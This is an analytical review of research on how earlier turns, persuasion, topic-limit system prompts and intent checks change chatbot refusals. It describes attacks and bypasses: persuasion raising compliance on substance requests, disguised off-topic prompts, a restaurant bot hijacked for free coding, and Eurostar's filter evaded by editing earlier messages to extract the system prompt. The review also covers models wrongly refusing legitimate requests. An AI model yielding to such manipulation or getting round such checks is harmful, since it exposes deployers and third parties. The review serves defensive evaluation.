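The contrast explanation fits the results better. All nine models complied more often after the larger version of the same question than after an unrelated refusal. The difference ranged from 0.7 to 22.8 points and was significant for seven of them. But four models still complied less often than when asked the question alone, because the increase was too small to offset the effect of the earlier exchange.

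That effect can be strong. Answering an ordinary factual question first lowered compliance with the next request on all nine models, significantly on seven. Compliance on the other two, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.8, was already so low that it had little room to fall. Perhaps a neutral, factual answer makes a harsh personal verdict look out of place in the next turn. The drop may be specific to these questions, since Jordan found none with requests from public test sets.

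An impossible booking resembles the unrelated refusal in that the customer gets nothing and the next request isn't a smaller version of the first. If that similarity is what matters, an impossible task would make most of these models less likely to comply with the next request, which is the opposite of the claim. But the comparison is loose, because a refusal leaves an example of refusing in the conversation and "that date doesn't exist" does not. Researchers could test the claim by adding an impossible first task to Jordan's four conditions, keeping the final request identical and controlling for length and wording. They would also need an unrelated question that the model answers, which Jordan's design lacks, to separate the effect of failure from that of a change of subject.

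#### How often Opus 5 really refused

Opus 5 often gave part of the larger ranking instead of refusing outright. Both judges recorded a full refusal in only 57.5% of its conversations. After those refusals, it complied with the smaller request 42.3% of the time, compared with at least 97% in the other conversations. Part of the headline figure therefore comes from conversations in which the model had already started doing what the user wanted.

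But comparing 42.3% with the direct rate of 29.3% would understate the effect, because the questions that drew full refusals were probably the ones Opus 5 was least willing to answer. When Jordan kept only the full refusals and compared each question with its own direct rate, the gain was 27.0 or 33.7 points, depending on the weighting, so most of the effect remains, at least for this kind of question.

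The models that became stricter showed no sign of recognising the technique. When a question came after a larger version of the same question, none of the 5,400 replies mentioned persuasion.

### Opinions and usable content

The most important limit on these results is that the questions asked for opinions about institutions. Someone who learns which advertising agency a model considers complacent can't do much with the answer, whereas the hotel customer could directly use a guest's address. The reasons for refusing probably differ too. Two AI coders read the refusals that the 60 questions drew when sent alone, and for 53 questions they agreed that the reason was a lack of knowledge. Declining to guess and then offering a hedged guess is not the same kind of failure as disclosing a guest's address.

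Jordan ran a second test on six of the models, with requests from ten public test sets, using only requests that a model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. Most refusals in these sets were of requests for usable content, such as instructions, code or a message to send. No model complied significantly more often after refusing a larger version of the request. The largest increase was 4.0 points, for GPT-5 mini.

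Opus 5, which had gained 36.5 points on the opinion questions, fell by 13.3 points. This drop may be due to chance, because it comes from only 30 requests with one conversation each per condition, and the margin of error runs from a fall of 33.3 points to a rise of 6.7. But the data rule out a gain close to the earlier one. The technique did worse when Jordan counted only conversations in which the model had actually refused the larger request, with compliance falling by 16.0 points on Gemini 3.1 Pro and 28.0 points on Gemini 3 Flash.

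These requests came from sets labelled harmless or controversial. Jordan left out the openly harmful ones, so the test doesn't show how refusing a larger request affects an assistant's response to a later request that every assistant ought to decline.

#### Asking for an explanation instead

The content of the request had a much larger effect than the order of the conversation. Jordan had a model rewrite each of 265 refused requests for usable content as a request for an explanation of the same topic. The models answered 263 of the rewritten requests on all four attempts.

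Some of the originals would also have passed four times in a row by chance, because the models had refused them only some of the time. Jordan estimated from the earlier refusal rates that about 29 of the 265 would have done so if rewriting had made no difference. A stricter count reduces the 263 to 257, which is still far above 29.

The new wording may explain part of the effect, as it may with Tian and Tandon's rewritten messages. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) reports that wording alone can determine whether a model refuses, and Jordan acknowledges that the experiment did not control for wording.

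The result is not necessarily bad for a defender. A hotel assistant that explains why guests' addresses are confidential, but won't disclose one, is behaving sensibly. But an "explanation" could still contain the usable details that the model had refused to give. A tester would therefore need to judge each reply against the original request, even if the reply looks harmless as an answer to the rewritten version.

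#### The scope of a refusal

Jordan suggests that a model tends to stay consistent with its own previous turn, so its next answer depends on what the first refusal covered. A model that declines to present a ranking as objective truth can still offer one hedged opinion without contradicting itself, but one that declines to write harmful instructions has implicitly declined a shorter version too. On this account, an assistant that refused to list every guest's address would also refuse to give a single guest's address.

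The explanation fits the results but remains untested. When a refusal ended by offering something close to the smaller request, that request tended to succeed. The association disappeared once Jordan accounted for what the smaller request was for and whether the model had actually refused the larger one. In all five cases where such an offer preceded a request for usable content, the request failed.

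Consistency also can't explain refusals that come from a filter instead of the model. When Jordan sent 7,664 test prompts to Opus 5, the provider's filter stopped 794 and the model refused 790. About half of the refusals a user would have seen therefore came from the filter, which may treat the next message quite differently. A deployer who measures the effect of earlier turns should record filter blocks and model refusals separately.

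### When the model grants the first request

A first request that the model carries out can also affect the next one, and the evidence for this involves harmful content. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash for help in making six regulated substances. They tested seven principles of persuasion, including authority, scarcity and commitment, and paired each persuasive prompt with a similar one that lacked the principle. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt version, or 126,000 in all.

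Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3% on average. Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, had earlier found a rise of roughly 40 points, but they used an older, smaller model and, for part of the study, an easier request.

Commitment had the largest effect. When the conversation began with an answer to an easier request of the same kind, compliance rose from 47% to 83%. Meincke and colleagues warn against using the results to rank the principles, because the effects depended heavily on how the prompts expressed them. Wording also mattered in the prompts without persuasion, where average compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a wider gap than the average effect of persuasion.

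Jordan tested the same three models, so the earlier turns can be compared. The table shows the change from the direct request, in percentage points. The first two columns are from Jordan's opinion questions, and the third is from Meincke and colleagues' commitment condition.

| Model | After an answered factual question | After a refused larger request | After an answered request of the same kind |
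|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | −34.5 | +5.2 | +33.1 |
| Haiku 4.5 | −29.5 | −16.0 | +15.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −10.5 | −2.2 | +59.9 |

The sizes are not comparable across the two studies. Jordan counted only full compliance, while the third column also includes replies that named ingredients but withheld quantities. According to Jordan, Meincke and colleagues also scripted the earlier compliant replies, whereas the models in Jordan's test wrote their own.

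Haiku 4.5's smaller rise in the third column may be a poor measure of its resistance. The published averages imply that it already complied about 82% of the time in the comparison condition, so its rate could rise by at most about 18 points.

In both the first and third columns, the models had granted the earlier request, yet all three models' compliance fell in one column and rose in the other. Whether the model completed the earlier task seems to matter less than how closely that task resembled the next one.

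In the hotel example, booking a room is more like the factual question, because it discloses nothing about anyone. Reading out the customer's own address from the guest records is closer to the unwanted request. If the pattern carries over to agents, an assistant that has just disclosed one record legitimately might be more likely to disclose another improperly. Neither study used tools, so deployers would need to test this prediction.

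### Persisting after a refusal

Jordan's users made one smaller request and then stopped. Real users may keep asking, and if they do, a refusal in the first turn is a weak predictor of how the conversation ends.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated 5,970 conversations with 14 models. Each began with a request that looked harmful but had an innocent purpose. The models' first replies supplied between 10.5% and 37.6% of the harmless information the user needed. When the user then explained the purpose, the total rose to between 37.0% and 75.2%, depending on the model. When the user only objected, rephrased the request or made small talk, it reached between 15.3% and 49.6%. So the models responded much more to new information than to pressure. Whether they should accept such an explanation is a separate question, which concerns intent checks.

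Zheng and colleagues also scored harmfulness from 1 to 5 and found that a flat refusal at the start gave no lasting safety advantage. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3-Next-80B looked equally safe on their first replies, with both averaging 1.5. After users explained themselves, Haiku's conversations averaged 2.1 and Qwen's 3.9.

Part of the rise comes from the scoring. Each conversation received the score of its most harmful reply, so the score, like a cumulative success rate, cannot fall as the conversation gets longer.

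*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models which had first refused harmful requests became substantially more likely to comply when the user kept pressing over many turns. Jordan, on the other hand, cites work by Singhania and colleagues (2025) in which the success rate of multi-turn attacks fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. That comparison is observational, and the attacks that meet an immediate refusal may be the more blatant ones. To test whether the refusal itself protects the model, researchers would have to run otherwise identical conversations with and without an initial refusal and have the user persist for the same number of turns in each.

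## Topic limits in customer-facing assistants

If a hotel builds its assistant on a general-purpose model, the assistant can also write Python and explain fractions. Many companies don't want their assistants to answer off-topic requests, because the answers cost money and can embarrass the company. Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) describes an experimental assistant that introduces itself to users as a tool for finding information about business and trade. Such an assistant also needs something that keeps the model on topic.

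Suppose the hotel customer asks for a double room on Friday and, in the same message, for help with a child's fractions homework. The homework is out of scope but harmless, so only a topic limit would block that request.

The easiest limit to set up is a system prompt. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2026) gave each of 21 test assistants a system prompt with its role, what it may and must not do, example answers and a stock reply for requests outside its job. A stock reply works well when the whole message is off topic. With the hotel message, the model has to decide for itself whether to send only the stock reply or also book the room.

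One harmful part is a good reason to block a message, but one off-topic part may not be. Suppose a customer sends a hotel's assistant a booking request with a homework question attached. A topic classifier that checks whether any part of the message concerns the hotel will let the homework question through. One that checks whether every part does will also block a customer who mentions a sick dog while cancelling a room. A deployer who asks for a filter on "off-topic messages" hasn't specified which rule to use.

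Some companies also have the assistant search a fixed set of documents and answer from what it finds. A search for the hotel message would return room types and cancellation terms, but nothing about fractions. The model learned fractions in training, so it can still explain them unless another check requires every statement in the reply to come from a document. That check wouldn't protect the other guest's address if the permitted documents included guest records. Withholding tools doesn't prevent the model from doing the homework either, because it can write text without them.

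### Twenty-one assistants and an exam

Lei and colleagues tested how well models stay on topic when the system prompt is the only topic limit. For each assistant, ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 on-topic questions, and three people checked that they fit the assistant's job. The off-topic questions, the same 3,351 for every assistant, came from MMLU, a public collection of multiple-choice exam questions on subjects from astronomy to international law.

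A Llama model then rewrote each exam question for each assistant to sound like part of its job. In one example, a question about writing a mixed number as a fraction became a query about a client's transaction during a compliance audit. This produced 70,371 disguised questions in English.

None of these messages combined two tasks. A disguised question uses the vocabulary of the assistant's job but contains no request that the assistant is there to handle, so the test has no equivalent of the hotel room. It measures how on-topic wording affects refusals, but not how a real on-topic task would affect them.

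The table gives English-language results for some of the models, as percentages. The combined score is 2*AR* / (*A* + *R*), where *A* is the share of on-topic questions accepted and *R* is the average of the two refusal rates.

| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Disguised off-topic refused | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 | 95.2 | 97.5 |
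| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 97.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 | 63.4 | 89.0 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1 | 99.9 | 76.4 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 | 98.9 | 37.3 | 79.9 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1 | 99.3 | 28.7 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 | 92.7 | 77.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 | 78.0 | 60.1 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 | 69.7 | 4.2 | 53.9 |

Disguising a question usually made models much less likely to refuse it. Across the 12 open models in the main comparison, the average refusal rate fell from 69.7% for plain questions to 25.8% for disguised ones. But two of the closed models, since replaced by newer ones, refused more than 95% of both kinds, so a system prompt alone can evidently keep a strong model on topic fairly well. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the reverse pattern, answering most of the plain exam questions and refusing most of the disguised ones, perhaps because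 the disguise made them look like attempts at manipulation, which the system prompts also warned against.

The combined score could mislead a buyer. Mistral 24B scored higher than Qwen-3 235B but refused more than a quarter of the on-topic questions. Qwen accepted nearly all of the on-topic questions and refused nearly all of the plain off-topic ones. A hotel whose customers rarely disguise off-topic questions would be much better off with Qwen.

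Some of the failures are also debatable. A bank's assistant that converts a number in what appears to be a client's transaction may be doing its job, even if the problem came from a school exam. The rewriting may also have changed the content of some questions. An automated check found that the content matched 98.6% of the time, but when five models answered both versions of the banking assistant's questions, each model gave the same answer to both versions only 73–77% of the time.

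#### Small changes to the setting

The wording of the system prompt seems to matter a lot. Llama-3.3 refused 68.9% of the disguised questions as a human-resources assistant but only 4.2% across all 21 assistants. If the two figures come from comparable runs, it refused only about 1% in the other 20 roles. The other four models that Lei and colleagues examined in the human-resources role also refused more often there than on average.

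Longer prompts helped up to a point. Llama-3.3 refused 18.4% of plain off-topic questions with only the first of the prompt's eight paragraphs, 84.6% with six, and 70.7% with all eight. Mistral refused 6.8% of disguised questions with one paragraph and 76.6% with eight, but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 90.6% to 71.7%.

Reasoning had no consistent effect on refusal rates. It lowered one 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's refusal rate on plain off-topic questions from 96.5% to 37.9%, but raised a 30-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's refusal rate on disguised questions from 24.0% to 93.1%.

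The human-resources assistant also refused fewer off-topic questions when it had just answered one disguised question. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for plain off-topic questions fell from 99.6% to 53.0%. Mistral and Gemma still refused almost all plain questions, but their refusal rates for disguised ones fell by more than 50 percentage points. This fits the pattern in the persuasion experiments, where granting one request made a model more likely to grant another of the same kind.

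On-topic questions could also weaken the limit. In a test of the banking assistant, Gemma answered disguised off-topic questions much more often after a run of on-topic ones, while Qwen-3's behavior hardly changed. A hotel customer who asks about breakfast, parking and check-in before bringing up the homework unintentionally creates a similar conversation.

### Reminding the model

Lei and colleagues tried adding one of two short reminders after the user's message. A policy reminder directs the model back to its system prompt before it answers. A query reminder has the model restate the user's question in its shortest form, which should remove any disguise, and then respond.

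| Model | On-topic accepted, without and with policy reminder | Disguised refused, without and with policy reminder | Change in combined score, policy reminder | Change in combined score, query reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6 → 98.3 | 4.2 → 85.4 | +41.1 | +23.3 |
| Qwen-3 30B | 84.6 → 86.2 | 24.0 → 96.8 | +26.8 | +18.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 → 98.2 | 63.4 → 73.4 | +2.9 | +3.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7 → 56.6 | 37.3 → 93.8 | −8.5 | +3.7 |
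| Gemma-3 27B | 73.7 → 37.1 | 18.2 → 69.3 | −12.7 | −6.4 |

The headline gain of 41% for Llama-3.3 is 41 points in the combined score. Adding one sentence raised the model's refusal rate on disguised questions by 81 points and barely worsened its handling of on-topic questions.

The same one-sentence policy reminder led other models to refuse many on-topic questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused 43% of them, and Gemma refused 63%. In Chinese, the reminder cut Mistral's acceptance of on-topic questions from 75.4% to 30.5%. So a deployer can't rely on Llama's result to adopt the reminder, and has to test it on the model and in the languages that customers will use.

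The experiment also doesn't show how a reminder works on a message with two tasks. The shortest form of the hotel message might keep both the booking and the homework, or drop one. A model referred back to its system prompt might decline only the homework, or it might send the stock reply and ignore the booking.

Lei and colleagues also trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten assistants to separate on-topic from off-topic questions, and both did worse overall. Gemma's combined score fell from 63.8 to 58.2, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model's fell from 50.9 to 8.9. After training, both refused far fewer of the plain off-topic questions.

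### Failures in public

A customer-service bot may go off topic because the company never set a limit, set it wrongly, or set one that somebody then got around. Each problem needs a different fix, but news stories tend to treat all three as the same.

**Chipotle**'s assistant, Pepper, which takes orders on Facebook Messenger, probably had no effective topic limit. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers discovered in March 2026 that Pepper would also answer programming questions and write Python. Rob Dezendorf, a technologist in Brooklyn, later built on another developer's work to connect Pepper to an open-source coding tool, and programmers could use it for free until Chipotle changed the system. This went beyond asking off-topic questions because it reached the service behind the chat window from outside. A topic limit doesn't control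 who can connect to that service, but a good one would have made Pepper of little use for coding.

It is unclear what Pepper runs on. Gizmodo identifies the system as Amelia, made by IPsoft. The project page quoted in *ChipotlAI-Max* (Downes, 2026) also names Amelia and adds that it is "not Claude, not GPT". Pepper dates from 2020, and an ordering bot of that period would not normally write working code, so somebody may have added a newer language model. Without an account from Chipotle, it remains possible that the company had set a limit that failed.

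Screenshots of such conversations are poor evidence on their own. *The McDonald's AI Story Was Fake*, a blog post, reports that someone made up a very similar viral story about a McDonald's bot called Grimace. The Chipotle story has better support because Dezendorf published software that used the service, and the company then shut off that use.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that an assistant on Gap's website answered questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. EMARKETER's *Gap’s AI chatbot slip-up spotlights rising brand safety concerns* includes an explanation from Sierra, the startup that supplied the software. Sierra said that a "bad actor" had tried to manipulate the assistants of more than a dozen clients, and that its abuse detection stopped all the attempts except those on Gap's assistant, whose guardrails were "inadvertently misconfigured". Sierra says it has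 corrected the settings.

As the supplier, Sierra has an interest in blaming a setting rather than its product, but its explanation is plausible if the same software stopped the same attempts elsewhere. Sierra's other clients would know whether it did.

In 2025, Ross Donald of the security firm Pen Test Partners examined the train company Eurostar's chatbot and bypassed its working filter. The customer's browser sent the whole conversation to the server with every message, but the server checked only the newest one, according to *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025). Donald could therefore alter earlier messages and have the model read text that the filter had never approved. The chatbot then revealed its system prompt and the name of the underlying model. Eurostar has since fixed the flaws.

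A customer could not have caused the Eurostar bypass just by adding a second request, because it required tampering with the conversation record. The case involved software that relied too heavily on the browser, and it gives little indication of how the filter would have handled a side request.

### From off-topic answers to harmful ones

Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question "has fundamentally lost control", and they treat the failure as a proxy for disabled safety guardrails. If this is right, a bot that writes Python at a burrito restaurant is a warning about much worse things. The hotel assistant shows why the inference is weak:

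| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **On topic** | Book a double room | Find another guest's home address |
| **Off topic** | Help with fractions homework | Write an email to steal a bank password |

A topic limit covers only the requests in the bottom row of the table, so even a perfect one would let the address lookup through. A harm guardrail covers only the requests in the right-hand column.

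Lei and colleagues' example of what is at stake has the same problem. They cite Air Canada, which had to honour an offer its chatbot made to a customer. The chatbot was answering a question about fares. Its answer was wrong but on topic, so a topic limit is not meant to block it.

An assistant that ignores a topic limit may still refuse harmful requests. General-purpose assistants answer exam questions because no one has told them not to, yet they decline many harmful requests. If a hotel's assistant ignores its topic rule, the hotel has, at worst, something like a general-purpose assistant on its website, though one that may have access to the hotel's tools and data.

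Companies often guard against harm with separate software, too. QCon San Francisco's *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026), the summary of a conference talk, describes classifiers for jailbreaks, prompt injection and harmful content that screen the customer's messages and the agent's draft replies. A harmful-content classifier doesn't need information about the assistant's purpose, so it can keep working when a topic limit fails.

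A rough calculation shows what "weak evidence" means here. Suppose one in ten assistants has a faulty harm guardrail. Suppose also that 80% of the faulty ones answer an off-topic question, and so do 60% of the sound ones, because topic limits often fail for reasons of their own. The probability that an assistant is faulty, once it has answered the question, is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13

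The off-topic answer raises the probability from 10% to 13%. If a single mechanism controlled both topic and harm, the figures might instead be 90% and 10%, and the same answer would raise the probability to 50%. These numbers are all invented to show that the inference depends on how much the two guardrails have in common.

Topic limits and safeguards against harmful requests may have overlapped at Gap. Sierra said its abuse detection should have caught the off-topic questions, so the wrong setting could also have disabled protection against harmful requests. The reported answers were embarrassing, but they don't show whether that protection was disabled.

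The bypass at Eurostar got Donald past the filter regardless of what the filter was looking for, but the harm was limited by what the chatbot could do. A Eurostar spokesperson told City AM that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk (*Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*). *Eurostar chatbot analysis*, by a developer of the testing tool Promptfoo, argues that getting past the filter of a public help bot with no tools or private data merely lets a user steer the model with different text. Donald made a similar point, that the same bypass would matter much more if such a bot handled bookings and personal details in the future.

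An off-topic answer can also be risky. When reporters at The Information asked about psychedelic mushrooms, the chatbot of AutoRabit, a company that helps developers manage code, advised first-time users to take a smaller dose. Glean's chatbot, built to promote a workplace search product, responded to requests for medical and legal advice about an injured party guest. A topic limit would have prevented both answers, but they don't show that a guardrail against harm failed, because a general-purpose assistant might well have given them too.

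The inference is stronger for the address lookup than for the fraudulent email. Developers train models to refuse to help with fraud in any setting, whereas the hotel's ban on disclosing guest details may exist only as a line in the same system prompt as the topic limit. A model that disregards one line might disregard the other, although its training may also make it more likely to protect privacy than to refuse homework questions. The 21 system prompts in OffTopicEval would be useful for testing this because they also forbid, for example, revealing sensitive data, processing transactions and impersonating staff. The exam questions don't test those rules.

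## What an intent check can and cannot tell

An intent check is a guardrail that assesses what the user is trying to achieve as well as the words used. It could stop the address lookup that a topic limit lets through.

An intent check can fail in two ways. It may miss a harmful purpose that the message reveals, usually because harmless text outweighs it. Or the message may not reveal the purpose, because an honest customer and a malicious one would write the same thing. Better analysis of the text can fix only the first problem.

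### How the check reaches a verdict

The check infers the user's purpose from the message, the earlier conversation and, in some products, the account's history. It then compares that purpose with a policy. For the hotel message, it might infer that the customer wants to book a room and find out where another guest lives. The hotel's policy allows the booking but forbids revealing the guest's address.

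*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) expresses the verdict under the policy as *H* = *h*(*T*, *I*, *C*), where *T* is the text, *I* is the user's intent, and *C* is the context, such as the user's role and permissions. A check can read *T* and perhaps some of *C*, but it has to infer *I*. A security team analysing a malicious program after a break-in and a criminal adapting the same program for an attack may use much the same technical vocabulary, but the policy should treat them in opposite ways.

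Some guard models infer the intent as a separate step. *DT-Guard* (2026) presents one that learns to identify the intent first, then the category of risk, then whether the message is safe. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues had people describe in one sentence what the user wanted in each of 1,275 difficult prompts, and label the prompt safe or harmful. The researchers then trained classifiers to write such a sentence before giving a verdict.

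The classifiers did slightly better when training rewarded them for describing the intent as a person would. The researchers' best classifier, trained this way, averaged an F1 score of 0.836 on five public test sets. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed harmful prompts and false alarms. A version rewarded only for the right label and format averaged 0.818, and GPT-5.4, with no special training for the job, averaged 0.815.

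The human descriptions were guesses too, because the annotators saw only the prompt and could not ask the sender. They agreed moderately on whether a prompt was harmful, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People would presumably agree more on ordinary messages, since the researchers had picked prompts that were hard for an earlier classifier. But a check trained on these labels learns how a careful reader would interpret a prompt, and that interpretation does not always match what the sender wanted.

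### Missing a purpose that is in the text

The hotel customer asks for the address openly, so the check has the evidence it needs, but it can still miss the request if it averages harm scores over the whole message. A check that writes out the intent in one sentence can also miss it. For the hotel message, it might write that the customer wants a double room for Friday. This describes most of the message accurately, and the stated intent breaks no rule. One sentence can mention both purposes, but Ferrao and colleagues did not study messages with an ordinary task attached, so their results don't show how often a check would leave one out.

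The error analysis shows that a cover story in a prompt can determine how a classifier describes the prompt's intent. On two of three sets of prompts, 64% and 69% of the simplest classifier's errors were harmful prompts that it labelled safe, often after its description of the intent had followed the cover story. The classifier also labelled some innocent prompts that contained alarming words as harmful, even though it had described their purpose correctly.

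Three more elaborate training methods together corrected 66% to 73% of these errors, depending on the set. This counts an error as corrected if a model trained with any of the three methods gave the right label, but a deployer would normally run only one model. All three methods failed on about 30% of the errors, including some on dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

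The obvious way to improve the check for side requests is to make it list every purpose it finds and compare each one with the policy. Like scoring the parts of a message separately, this would cause more false alarms.

### Harmful plans made of harmless steps

When an agent splits a job into steps, each step can look like ordinary front-desk work even if the whole plan is harmful.

*Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a study by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), tested this with 14 requests that sounded like routine office work in finance, IT security and human resources. A planning model divided each request into three steps for other agents. Ten of the 14 plans (71%) broke a company policy, although every step had passed the safety classifiers. In one case, the user wanted board members to see live customer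 account data on their personal devices. The steps were to extract the records, reformat them and publish them to an outside service. Together, these steps sent personal data out of the company without the required approval.

Ahad and colleagues propose checking the whole plan before any agent starts work. A language model reads the plan and has to cite any policy clause the plan breaks, while fixed rules track where the data would go. Together, the two checks caught all ten confirmed cases and flagged none of eight harmless plans.

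These figures are weaker evidence of the check's accuracy than they appear. A case counted as confirmed only if the language-model check had judged the plan unsafe, so the check could not have missed a confirmed case. In the other four scenarios, a different judge found a violation but the check was uncertain. Eight harmless plans are also too few to rule out frequent false alarms. A check that wrongly flags 31% of harmless plans would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the eight.

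The study describes the steps as passing six families of classifier, but only two decided whether a step passed. A third family flagged 16 of the 42 steps, but it was no better than chance at telling the 42 from harmless steps. Several classifiers check for things like toxic language, which has little to do with a company's rules on data. The plan check was built around those rules, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage came from checking the whole plan.

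The steps were also less harmless than the headline result suggests. When another language model scored each step alone against the policy, 12 of the 14 plans contained a step that scored 4 out of 5, the score that counted as a violation for a whole plan. Checking each step against the policy might therefore have caught most of these plans. Ahad and colleagues say they have proved that no better classifier of single steps can close the gap, but their claim holds only when every step is harmless.

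In some scenarios, the planning model sent data to an outside destination that the request never mentioned. The user in such a case may not be malicious. A plan check can catch the transfer because it looks at what the plan would do, whatever the user intended.

### The same words from honest and malicious users

Suppose the hotel customer books a room, then says that another guest left a scarf at breakfast and asks the assistant for her home address to post it back. Someone who found a scarf and a stalker could both send exactly the same message.

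A check that reads only the text can't distinguish a stalker from an honest customer who sends the same message. For any such message, it blocks the same share of malicious senders as of honest ones. If one in 100 people who send the message is a stalker, the probability that a given sender is a stalker remains 1%, however carefully the check reads it.

In *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent*, Xu, Ying and colleagues (2026) surveyed 95 people about seven everyday requests of this kind. They told respondents that refusing could turn away a normal user and that answering could help a malicious one. The table shows the percentage who leaned each way.

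| What the user asks, and why | Answer | Not sure | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers get personal information online, to prevent it | 56.9 | 28.4 | 14.7 |
| Common scams, to find out whether the user's parents fell for one | 53.7 | 32.6 | 13.7 |
| Common gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5 | 37.9 | 12.6 |
| How a burglar in the news did it, out of curiosity | 47.4 | 29.5 | 23.1 |
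| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2 | 42.1 | 34.7 |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6 | 21.1 | 66.3 |
| Which pornographic sites to block for the user's child | 9.5 | 17.9 | 72.6 |

At most 57% of respondents supported answering any given request, so a deployer can't simply follow what users expect. The stated purpose seems to have mattered less than the subject. The request from a parent who wanted to block pornographic sites got the least support, despite its protective purpose, while nearly half of respondents would answer a question about burglary asked out of curiosity. With 95 respondents, each figure could be off by about ten points, so the order of the first four rows means little. The survey asked only whether to answer, not what a good answer would contain.

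In a separate question, 66.3% of respondents said a model had at least once refused a request they considered legitimate. This doesn't show how common such refusals are, since one refusal in years of use would be enough for a yes.

Xu and colleagues also built a filter that rated the motive behind a message. They had a language model add detail to harmful requests to make them resemble ordinary queries. Averaged over 11 models used as the filter, about 96% of these requests got through with one way of adding detail and 87% with another. A filter given a description of the technique blocked most of them. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests this filter would block. A deployer would need that figure most, because honest users also explain their circumstances in detail.

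#### What criminals' logs show

Cisco's security research group, Talos, studied prompt logs that criminals had accidentally exposed online. Its August 2026 report, *Keep going bro you've got this*, found that guardrails gave little protection, whichever model the criminals used. The criminals rarely needed sophisticated techniques, because models often accepted unverified claims that the user was authorized to do the work. The logs come only from people careless enough to expose them, so they can't show how often guardrails stop others.

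According to Talos, the central challenge for guardrails is to support legitimate security work without helping criminals. Nick Biasini of Talos told Axios that models are "in a tough spot" because some people look for vulnerabilities for a living (*Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, 2026).

Some failures in the logs were avoidable. One model described a bulk-mail scheme as close to phishing, then reversed its verdict when the user claimed the recipients were existing customers. The names of the mailing lists contradicted this claim, but the model invented an explanation for them. A check that compared the claim with the evidence already available could have done better.

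#### Evidence from outside the message

If the text of a request can't distinguish two users, other information might. The hotel could check whether the customer and the other guest share a booking. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a developer fixing a program or from someone planning to break into it. OpenAI therefore vets users and offers those it approves fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. It also considers recent account activity when deciding whether a request needs extra checks.

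This works to the extent that honest and malicious users have different records. A new account has no record, and a stolen account shows the record of its original owner. Axios reports that some of the hackers appeared to be using compromised company accounts.

Conversation history can also change a model's decision without revealing anything about the user. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that models complied with 75.3% of ambiguous security requests made directly. The rate was 57.8% after invented replies that refused the same request and 81.0% after invented replies that accepted it.

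### How often an alarm is right

Even a very accurate check can be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm, because most users are honest. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is malicious, and that a check catches 99% of malicious requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would produce these results:

| | Malicious | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 99 | 9,999 |
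| Allowed | 1 | 989,901 |

The share of alarms that are right is

99 / (99 + 9,999) ≈ 0.0098

or about 1%. The alarm still carries information, since it raises the probability of malice from 0.01% to about 1%. But for every malicious request it flags, the check also flags 101 harmless ones.

Blocking every flagged request makes sense only if letting one malicious request through would do more harm than wrongly blocking 101 harmless ones. Help with a biological weapon clearly meets that standard. For a hotel, the answer depends partly on whether the guardrail blocks only the address or the room as well, because an honest customer loses much less in the first case.

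**Asking a question** inconveniences an honest user less, but a malicious user can answer it too. In Zheng and colleagues' test, some models gave considerably more harmful replies after an explanation. A question is most useful when the hotel can verify the answer, for example a booking number shared by both guests.

A provider can also delay the reply while it checks the request again. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes this as a first step with lower consequences for the user, and OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about a further check does not necessarily mean they broke a rule. If a second check were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, it would leave 98 malicious requests and about 100 harmless ones flagged, so about half of the remaining alarms would be correct. But two checks that read the same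 text will share many of their mistakes, and the second adds nothing when a malicious request and a harmless one are worded identically.

**Reviewing later** lets the provider combine several alarms from one account, which together are better evidence than one. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes safeguards that may temporarily limit access once suspicious activity passes a threshold. It says they may flag legitimate security work, and that users can appeal. For an earlier model, OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a programme that let affected users regain access by verifying their identity. But at two minutes each, the 10,098 alarms in the example would take about 337 hours to read. Later review also can't protect the hotel guest, because the customer already has her address.

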